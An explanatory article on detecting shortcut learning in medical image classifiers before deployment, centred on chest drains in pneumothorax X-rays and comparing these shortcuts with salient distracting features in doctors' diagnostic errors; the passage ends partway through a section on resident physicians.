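# Using concept attribution to find shortcuts based on salient cues before deployment

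## Shortcuts, concepts and the three questions an audit must answer

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a pattern that gives right answers on data like its training data but does not hold where people later use the model. Most documented cases concern classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs, X-rays or sentences into categories. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on pasture but miss a cow on a beach, because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and its output came to depend on the grass. The name comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that failures researchers had studied separately, under headings such as dataset bias and covariate shift, were one phenomenon. An older name is the Clever Hans effect,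 after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

Many of the cases come from medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists several, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19. To find such a shortcut before a hospital installs the model, an auditor can use concept attribution, which scores how strongly the model's internal state or output depends on a property that people can name, such as "grass" or "chest drain present". The main alternative is a counterfactual test, which changes only that property and records what happens to the output. Attribution needs labelled examples of the property, while a counterfactual test needs versions of an input that differ only in that property, which can be hard to get for medical images.

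### How a classifier comes to depend on the wrong cue

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, but doesn't specify how the model should produce those outputs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a model that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using images and labels, without being told what makes a bird a waterbird. If the background also predicts the label, the model can use that instead.

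In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. The network learned to go by location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere.

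The network relied on location when shape would have served as well, seemingly in part because location was easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) independently varies how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, the networks did not use the features in the statistically optimal way, and could favor a more available feature over a more predictive one.

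A *salient cue* is a conspicuous, easily extracted property of an input that correlates with the answer in the training data. *Core evidence* means the properties that bear on the answer wherever people use the model, such as the visible signs of the disease. A *shortcut* is a learned dependence on a cue that predicts the answer in training but not, or much less, in deployment. A salient cue is therefore a problem only if the model's output depends on it and it stops being informative in deployment.

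The link between cue and answer can come from the world, as when waterbirds spend their time near water, or from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more data of the same kind only helps so much. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

Ordinary testing does not catch the problem either. Developers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any correlation in the data then appears in both parts, so a model that uses it scores well on both. In the star-and-moon case, the shape rule and the location rule would have scored the same on such a test.

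### The chest-drain example

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. Hospital archives hold many X-rays of patients who already had a drain, so drains are correlated with pneumothorax in these images.

A classifier that detects pneumothorax by spotting chest drains does best on the patients who need it least, because they have already been treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a model trained on a large public dataset.

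Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, set up a controlled version with real images. They chose training X-rays so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without it had none. They then tested a standard image network on two separate groups. The aligned group contained sick patients with drains and healthy patients without, while the misaligned group contained sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.995 on the aligned group and 0.23 on the misaligned group. The second figure is much worse than chance, because the healthy patient with a drain scored higher than the sick patient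 without one in about 77 of every 100 pairs.

Consider the crudest rule, which predicts pneumothorax if there is a drain and no pneumothorax otherwise. On a routine test set with the same 75% mix as the training data, this rule would be 75% accurate, even though it would be wrong for every misaligned patient. The mix can also be much more skewed. In CANDID-PTX, a public collection, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

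Newer and larger models can have the same problem. Kina and Petersen also tested two medical foundation models, which are general-purpose image networks pretrained on large collections, and trained only a small classifier on top. These did better overall, but one was still overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for patients without. The size of the effect varies considerably. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without in a model that learned from X-rays and medical text, a gap too small to raise concern on its own.

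### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network works in layers. The first layer turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, until the last produces the output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are the input's *activations* in that layer, and what one can read from them changes with depth. Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers to 16 successive blocks of their image network to predict the diagnosis from each. The classifiers' confidence stayed low through roughly the first 13 blocks, and patients with pneumothorax separated from the rest only after that.

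A model's raw activations mean nothing to a human reader. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed translating them into *concepts*, or properties that people can name. The user defines a concept by supplying examples, say thirty photographs of striped things, and looks for the direction in a layer's activations that separates those examples from others. This direction, called a *concept activation vector* (CAV), lets the user estimate how much "striped" contributes to the answer "zebra", or "drain" to the answer "pneumothorax". A concept score is one number for one named property, usually across a whole class of images, whereas the more familiar heatmap marks the important pixels of one image and leaves the viewer to decide what they depict.

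Such scores require an *auditing dataset*, a set of held-out examples labelled for the concept. This is an obstacle for drains, because CheXpert, the public collection that Kina and Petersen used, has no drain labels. They trained a second network to supply the labels and discarded the cases it was unsure about. Pedersen and colleagues also used automatic drain labels, for the patients without pneumothorax. Of five odd images that they picked out by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

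The counterfactual test compares the model's output on an X-ray with its output on a version that is identical except for the drain. The average change over many inputs is the *causal concept effect* of the drain. Since no one can X-ray the same chest at the same moment with and without a drain, researchers use generative models to edit the image.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, ran a similar test on a different cue, the direction from which the X-ray is taken. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a stronger artificial link between the view and the diagnosis than the last, and then edited the view in the test images. The edit changed 11% of predictions from the classifier trained with no link and 47% from the one trained with the strongest link. AUC on real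 images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so someone who checked only AUC would have had little reason to suspect the classifier most affected by the edit.

### Encoded, relied on, legitimate

When people say a model "has picked up" the chest drain, they may mean any of three things, and an audit has to distinguish them.

The weakest is that the drain is *encoded*, meaning that its presence can be read from the model's activations. This is usually tested with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover the property from a layer. Encoding is common and often incidental. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find several conditions in chest X-rays, then checked whether the activations also encoded the patient's age, which the networks had not been trained to predict. The activations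 did encode age, but weakly. Age estimates from the network for fluid around the lungs were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age.

*Reliance* is a stronger claim. It means that the output depends causally on the cue, so changing the cue changes the output. A probe cannot establish this, because later layers may never use what the probe reads (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probe accuracy and causal effect can diverge in a network that counts shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activations of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different total did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the same replacement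 changed the answer.

The drain example shows the same gap. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a pneumothorax classifier on CANDID-PTX, where it reached 93.3% accuracy. They then took X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a drain, and edited out the pneumothorax while keeping the drain. Accuracy fell to 17.9% on these 628 images because the classifier still labelled most of them as showing a pneumothorax. This edit changes the core evidence and holds the cue fixed, which is the reverse of the test described above. To check whether bad editing had caused the drop, they tested a second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, on the same images, and it scored 81.7%.

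A classifier like this may also have learned signs of the disease, as Kina and Petersen's network had. They left its inner layers unchanged and rescaled only its output scores, separately for patients with and without a drain, as though the disease were equally common in both groups. The AUC on the misaligned group rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had therefore already encoded signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in the final score.

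The last question is whether the reliance is *legitimate*, and no measurement on the model can settle it alone. Male-pattern baldness is more common in men, so a skin model may be right to take sex into account. Whether relying on the drain is legitimate depends on the task. If the task is to warn an emergency doctor of a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed, relying on the drain is an error. If a researcher wants to find old cases of collapsed lung in the same hospital's archive, the drain is good evidence, because the link between drain and diagnosis still holds there. The model, the probe result and the counterfactual result could be identical for both tasks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that calling a signal spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

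Treating the questions as one leads to mistakes in practice. Brown and colleagues compared chest X-ray models that encoded age to about the same degree. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in models trained on data where age was correlated with the diagnosis. A probe for age would have given similar results for both sets. They also examined a skin classifier that missed acne more often in older patients. The model strongly encoded age, and age was strongly correlated with acne in the data. Yet the disparity did not change systematically when they varied how much age information the model encoded, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause.

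### Debugging power

An explanation method is worth using in an audit if it helps somebody find and fix a real fault. Its *debugging power* has four parts: whether it detects an existing fault, whether it avoids false alarms, whether it identifies the cue, and whether its output guides a repair that works.

Adebayo and colleagues provide ways to measure much of this. Their motivating case is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it depends on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. To study such cases, they add artifacts, called *planted cues*, to the training data so that they know the right answer in advance. They confirm the fault with a counterfactual test, which also serves as the standard for judging explanations. They add the cue to images that the model had placed in another category and count how many switch to the category that went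 with the cue in training. They treat the model as faulty if more than 85% of the images switch, and as normal if fewer than 10% switch for every cue and category.

They use both kinds of model to test whether a faulty model's explanation points to the cue when the auditor already knows what to look for. A false-alarm measure compares the explanations of a normal and a faulty model on images that contain the cue. If the two look alike, the method will flag sound models as faulty. Another measure makes the same comparison on images without the cue, which represents the situation of an engineer who has never heard of the tag. If the explanations look alike here, the engineer gets no warning.

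These measures do not cover repair, which depends heavily on the cue having a name. Kina and Petersen's rescaling requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. It also lowered the AUC on the aligned group from 0.995 to 0.73, since much of that near-perfect score had come from the drain.

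## When reliance on a salient cue is an error and when it is sound evidence

Researchers give different reasons for calling a correlation spurious. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) sorted 287 papers by the reasons they gave, counting a paper more than once if it gave several. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not hold in new data. Others were that the cue has nothing to do with the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Only 4% used the definition from statistics, which counts a correlation as spurious when it is not causal.

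The statistical definition rules out too much. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might be fairly accurate.

### A criterion with two populations

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the complaint about new data a precise form. They split a model's input into core evidence and everything else. A cue outside the core evidence is spurious if both of these hold:

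- In training, the cue adds information about the answer beyond the core evidence: P(answer | core, cue) ≠ P(answer | core).
- In deployment, it adds none: P(answer | core, cue) = P(answer | core).

Statisticians call the equality *conditional independence*. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on a cue of this kind.

Tanaka and colleagues study models that predict which of several search algorithms will do best on an optimisation problem. Some of these algorithms only compare candidate solutions, so they behave identically when the scale on which solutions are scored is stretched without changing their order. Input features that change with the stretching are therefore irrelevant to how these algorithms perform. When the researchers stretched the test problems, the R² of their model (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that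 stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems. Other algorithms use the actual scores, and for those the same features can be core evidence.

The researchers knew that the cue was irrelevant because they knew how the algorithms work. They could not have learned this from the model. Judging whether reliance on a chest drain is an error also requires knowledge from outside the model. A concept score describes the model's behaviour on the auditing dataset, while the second condition concerns future patients.

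Data from several sites can help distinguish causal features from spurious ones. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) describes a method that replaces a feature's value with one drawn from another environment, such as a different hospital, and compares the effect across environments. Causal and spurious features may look equally important within one environment, but reliance on the spurious ones becomes unstable across environments. The method needs at least three environments and assumes that the causal mechanism is the same in all of them, which is itself a claim about the domain.

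The intended use also has to be specific. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely say which new populations a correlation should hold in. The answer cannot be all of them, because for any correlation one can imagine a population where it fails.

### How much a chest drain is worth

An invented example shows how much a cue's value as evidence can change between settings. Suppose that in the training archive, 60% of scans with a pneumothorax show a drain, compared with 2% of those without one. Among untreated patients, the figures are 5% and 2%, since a few people have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. In both settings, one patient in five has a pneumothorax, so the prior odds are 1 to 4.

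The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its frequency among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without the disease. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the finding. The prior odds here are 1 to 4. In the archive, the ratio is 60/2 = 30, so the odds become 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%. Among untreated patients, the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5, so the odds become 2.5 to 4, a probability of about 38%.

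| | Training archive | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible, with pneumothorax | 60% | 5% |
| Drain visible, without pneumothorax | 2% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a drain | 30 | 2.5 |
| Probability of pneumothorax if there is a drain | 88% | 38% |
| Probability of pneumothorax if there is no drain | 9% | 20% |

The last row matters most in an emergency department, where nearly everyone arrives without a drain. In the archive, a missing drain is good evidence of a healthy lung and lowers the probability of a pneumothorax from 20% to 9%. Among untreated patients, it provides almost no evidence. Suppose the signs in an untreated patient's lungs raise the odds of a pneumothorax fourfold. If the drain and the lung signs are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied, and the correct probability is about 49%. A model that treats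 the missing drain as it did in the archive would give 29%.

The ratio is better for comparing settings than the raw frequencies. If drains were half as common in both groups, at 30% and 1%, the ratio would still be 30 and a visible drain would be equally strong evidence. Medical statisticians have long known that a test's performance varies between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reviews this variation, known as the spectrum effect. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reserves the word "bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios change too.

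The invented 60% is fairly close to real data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites an earlier dataset in which about half of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, detected pneumothorax poorly in patients without a chest tube and notably better as the share of patients with tubes rose.

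### Cues that deserve some weight but get too much

Because a ratio of 2.5 is above 1, a drain is still informative about an untreated patient unless the lungs already settle the diagnosis, so it is not spurious by the strict criterion. The model's mistake is giving the drain too much weight. If evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, as it does in many simple classifiers, the correct weight is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.9, but the model uses ln 30 ≈ 3.4, so about a quarter of the weight is justified. Doctors can also give too much weight to a conspicuous finding.

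Giving such a cue some weight can be statistically sound. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyses a linear model whose inputs include causes of the answer and other features that only share a common source with them. The other features get zero weight on average if the causes are measured without error, but they get some weight if there is error. An X-ray measures a lung imperfectly, so even an ideal model of the archive would probably use the drain.

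Networks can rely on a salient cue more than is ideal. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate a feature's predictivity from its availability, the ease with which a network extracts it. To vary the two independently, they generated data from a core feature and a shortcut feature and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. A feature's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label, and they set this to 0.9 for the core feature. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its part of the input. In other runs, they made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through extra random network layers.

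Because they designed the data, they could work out the best possible classifier and use it as the standard:

bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they had each classifier label 900 points spread evenly over the combinations of the two features. They scored how closely its labels followed the shortcut and subtracted the same score for the core feature. The result runs from −1 for a classifier that follows only the core feature to +1 for one that follows only the shortcut.

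The optimal classifier sometimes uses the shortcut. In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the optimal classifier would give a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. It would give no weight to a shortcut with a predictivity of about 0.78. That shortcut is right about 78% of the time by itself but adds no information once the core feature is known. Testing how well a cue predicts the answer by itself would therefore not show whether it meets the criterion.

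When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation function was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference for very wide two-layer networks, using some approximations. In their analysis, availability does not affect which feature a linear network relies on, while a network with ReLU activation always relies more on the more available of two equally predictive features.

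The same thing happened with images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network. It favoured the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. They then used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the bird itself was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy again.

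*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the two are hard to separate in a trained model. Its measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one. Availability depends on the network as well as the cue. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), each input showed a handwritten digit beside a small photograph. Networks with ReLU relied mostly on the simple digits, but other activation functions could shift this reliance toward either image.

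For real X-rays, nobody knows the optimal classifier. A model that gives the drain its proper weight would have a concept score above zero for "drain", but so would a model that gives it four times too much weight. To tell these models apart, an auditor needs an estimate of the drain's likelihood ratio among the patients the model will serve.

### Age, sex, background and earlier treatment

Age is perhaps the hardest case, because it changes both a patient's risk and how the image looks. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc at the back of the eye. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) erased the directions for age and sex from the activations of six foundation models and retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. The classifier's AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease dataset, which covered retinal photographs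 and chest X-rays.

That loss has two possible explanations. The classifier may score older-looking eyes as diseased because the older patients in the data more often had the disease. Or the disease may change the eye as age does, so erasing age also erases signs of disease. To tell these apart, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, then repeated the erasure. Age and sex barely predict the diagnosis within such pairs, so only the biological overlap could still cause a loss. No loss exceeded 0.005 AUC, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset where erasure had lowered AUC by up to 0.09, had too few pairs to match on sex, but matching on age alone removed the loss.

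The matched test could miss a real overlap. When Sharma planted a strong overlap, erasure lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test, because the classifier recovered much of the erased signal from related directions.

Sharma's conclusion that the losses are best explained as shortcuts is premature by the criterion of Tanaka and colleagues. If glaucoma is more common among older patients at a clinic, and the photograph leaves some doubt, age is evidence there too. PAPILA is a clearer case of a shortcut, because its healthy participants are younger than its patients as a result of how the dataset was put together, and a clinic may not have the same age gap. The matched test shows how age helps the classifier, but how much of that help is legitimate depends on how common glaucoma is at each age in the clinic's area.

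Relying on an informative cue can still be unfair to individuals. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older than those whose eyes had the ten lowest, though Sharma detected no difference in the proportions of their optic discs. Brown and colleagues call the effect of an attribute such as age a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable.

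In their classifier for enlarged hearts, the network was less fair the more information about race it encoded. Some fairer versions performed just as well, so there was little reason to keep that information. In their classifier for fluid around the lungs, reducing the information about age made the model slightly fairer but less accurate, so the user has to choose between fairness and accuracy.

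Sex raises the same issue. Brown and colleagues warn that shortcuts based on such attributes are likely to amplify errors in atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. The attribute may also be invisible to people. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) shows that networks can identify sex from brain scans, and studies sex as a shortcut in Alzheimer's classifiers.

Whether relying on a scene background is an error depends mostly on the task. The water behind a waterbird is a distraction if the aim is to classify birds by their bodies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant evidence and the body is the spurious cue. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding up a fish, which has the label "tench" in ImageNet, a large public image collection. Only the fish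 counts as relevant, because the list of labels has no entry for "angler". Hands might be good evidence of a tench in an app for sorting anglers' photographs, but they would not help identify one in underwater photographs.

Unlike age and sex, a sign of earlier treatment, such as a chest drain, results from somebody's diagnosis, and some developers remove this cue. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains, and both of its detection systems still reached an AUC above 0.94.

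### Using every cue or only the stable ones

The best evidence for using all the available features comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The paper covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, each with data from more than one population. For each task, Nastl and Hardt picked out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, such as education and former smoking for diabetes. They trained some models on those features alone and others on all the available features, then tested both in a population the models had not seen. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in both the original population and the new one. Even effects of the outcome could help, such as high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely.

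Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the benchmarks favoured this result. In the three datasets they examined, many non-causal features had nearly the same relation to the outcome in both populations, while several supposedly causal ones did not. They then built an artificial example with one causal feature and several others. The model with all the features did better than the model with only the causal one when the other features kept their relation to the outcome, and worse when that relation reversed.

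The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also showed that causal features perform better only after a strong shift. Their finding is good evidence that moderate shifts in ordinary tabular data seldom justify discarding cues, but much weaker evidence about drains, whose link to the disease can nearly disappear when the model moves from an archive to an emergency department.

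The choice also depends on what one wants from the model. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature *stable* if the probability of the answer given that feature is the same in every environment. Using all the features suits someone who cares about average performance across environments like those in training, while using only the stable ones suits someone who needs the model to work well even in the worst environment. However, making a model more robust can worsen its performance on the original task. Tanaka and colleagues made their models more robust by also training them on stretched problems, but R² on the original problems fell by up to 0.31.

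A third option is to keep the unstable cue but relearn its weight in each new place. This is straightforward with labelled examples from the new hospital. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that it can also work without them, by using predictions from the stable features in place of labels. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among cases with the same label in the same environment. Drains probably violate this condition, because a working drain lets the lung re-expand and so reduces the signs that the stable part of the model would use.

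In the invented example, only 2.6% of untreated patients have a drain. A model that ignored drains would give these patients a 20% probability of pneumothorax when it should be 38%, and would be almost exactly right about the rest. A model that kept the archive's weights would give the 97% without a drain a probability of 9% when it should be 20%. Ignoring the drain is therefore clearly better for an emergency department than using the archive's weights. For a researcher searching the archive, ignoring it would mean giving scans with a drain a 20% probability of pneumothorax when it should be 88%.

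## What research on doctors' diagnostic errors shows about salient cues

Like classifiers, doctors sometimes give a conspicuous finding more weight than it deserves. Some researchers study this by reviewing past errors and sorting them by cause. Others write two versions of a patient's case, one with a misleading finding and one without, and compare the diagnoses doctors reach. This counterfactual test gives stronger evidence about salient cues than the reviews do.

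### How researchers classify diagnostic errors

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) reviewed 100 errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed what had contributed to each error. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. The most common single cause was *premature closure*, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

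Misjudging the salience of findings was another common cause of diagnostic errors. In one case, a patient with a high white blood cell count received a diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the patient had a bone marrow disorder, and the count had been stable. A high count is good evidence of infection in most patients, but much less so in someone whose count is always high.

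Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, analysed 583 diagnostic errors that doctors reported having made or seen. They classified each error by the step at which the diagnosis went wrong, then by what went wrong there. Ordering, performing and following up tests accounted for 44% of the errors, and the doctor's assessment of the evidence for 32%. Among the 162 most serious errors, doctors failed to consider the right diagnosis, or considered it too late, in 24% of cases, and gave too much weight to another diagnosis in 12%. A striking symptom, sign or test result that suggests the wrong disease could lead to either mistake.

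*The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them* (Croskerry, 2003) focuses on the mental processes behind errors, including failures of perception, rules of thumb that fail, and biases. Two well-known biases are *anchoring*, sticking to an early impression despite later evidence against it, and *availability bias*, judging a diagnosis likely because examples of it come easily to mind.

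In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (2021), Croskerry and Campbell used such labels to analyse 30 errors from two emergency departments. They identified 25 different biases, which occurred 168 times in total, or five to six times per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16 occurrences, and was usually among the first to appear in a case. Premature closure tended to come later. Croskerry and Campbell think that once certain biases occur, others inevitably follow.

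None of these studies can establish that a salient finding caused an error. The researchers selected cases because something had gone wrong, so they could not check whether doctors anchor just as often when the diagnosis is right. They also knew how each case had ended.

### Labels given after the outcome is known

People who know the right diagnosis tend to overestimate how likely it would have seemed at the time. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that this *hindsight bias* affects anyone who reviews a case to decide whether a doctor made an error.

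Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured how the outcome of a case affects which biases physicians identify in it. They gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of how a doctor had worked towards a diagnosis and asked which biases from a list were present. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, even though the doctor's reasoning was otherwise the same.

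The physicians also disagreed about which biases had occurred. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this, because Zwaan and colleagues recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members are particularly interested in diagnostic errors.

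Reviewers seem to agree more on where a diagnosis went wrong than on why. It is easier to see that a doctor never ordered a scan than to tell whether anchoring or overconfidence was the reason. Two investigators on Schiff and colleagues' study independently classified 60 of its cases by step, and their agreement was 0.58 on the same kind of scale that Zwaan and colleagues used. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because Schiff's investigators had worked with the classification before and Zwaan and colleagues had deliberately chosen ambiguous cases.

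Croskerry and Campbell offer the main defence of reviewing real errors. They argue that written cases remove the conditions in which doctors work, and cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of bias in medicine used hypothetical cases. Their own method included interviews with the doctors and notes on the state of the department, and they found that fatigue contributed to seven cases. They also distinguish hindsight from hindsight bias, and argue that an objective and knowledgeable reviewer can learn from an outcome without being misled by it.

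The point about context is fair, and interviews might well have improved agreement among Zwaan and colleagues' physicians. But a doctor interviewed after an error also knows the outcome. Croskerry and Campbell describe every bias they identified as only "probable", because biases are usually invisible. Their catalogue is therefore best used as a list of possible causes to test.

Experiments can also include some of the missing context. In *Diversion and deviation*, participants watched videos of patients with common conditions. Some versions added a distraction, such as the patient being anxious or speaking English as a second language. Diagnostic accuracy was 72% with the distractions and 80% without them.

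### Adding a misleading finding to the same case

A *salient distracting feature* is a finding that attracts doctors' attention because it is strongly associated with a particular disease, but is unrelated to the patient's actual problem. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patient whose muscles are weak because of an overactive thyroid. If the patient also takes a statin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle, a doctor may blame the statin and stop looking for other causes.

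They reanalysed an earlier study in which 34 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 50 medical students diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Participants had to diagnose four cases as quickly as possible. For another four, they first had to write down which findings supported or contradicted their initial idea, and then do the same for alternative diagnoses. Five experienced specialists identified the distracting features in each case and the wrong diagnoses these might trigger. The specialists did not know which answers had come from quick thinking and which from reflection.

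When the residents answered quickly, 29 of their 136 diagnoses were errors that matched a distracting feature. When they reflected, these errors fell to 16 and correct diagnoses rose from 58 to 71. Reflection made almost no difference to the students' diagnoses, probably because they knew too little to recognise the less noticeable evidence.

The study varied the instructions but not the findings in the cases. The specialists decided afterwards which features had been distracting, so Mamede and colleagues acknowledged that they would need an experiment to show that these features caused the errors.

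Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, ran such an experiment with 72 residents and 12 cases, six simple and six complex. They wrote each case in three versions: without a distracting feature, with one near the beginning, and with one near the end. Each resident diagnosed two simple and two complex cases in each version. These were the results for the complex cases:

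| Distracting feature | Correct diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 43% | 35–51% |
| Near the beginning | 18% | 13–23% |
| Near the end | 36% | 29–43% |

When a distracting feature came early, doctors made fewer than half as many correct diagnoses. The researchers found no significant effect when the feature came near the end.

A fall in accuracy does not by itself prove that the residents reasoned badly. Taking a statin is real evidence that a statin caused the weakness, so even a doctor who weighed everything perfectly would become somewhat less sure of the thyroid diagnosis after learning about it. But the order of the findings should make no difference, because likelihood ratios have the same product in any order. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower when the feature came early than when it was absent, but only seven points lower when it came late. The feature's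 value as evidence cannot explain the 18-point difference between early and late. It could explain some of the other seven points, though they could also be due to chance.

The salient feature pointed to the wrong disease every time, so the experiment does not measure how often such features mislead doctors in practice. The residents were in much the same position as Kina and Petersen's classifier when given only the misaligned group. When an ordinary patient who takes statins has weak muscles, a doctor who suspects the drug will sometimes be right.

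### Why some doctors resist a distracting feature

Doctors who know what separates similar diseases seem harder to mislead. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested 68 residents on this knowledge for six diseases. A week later, the residents diagnosed a case of each disease. Each case had two versions that were identical except that one contained an early distracting feature. Each resident received three cases with such a feature and three without.

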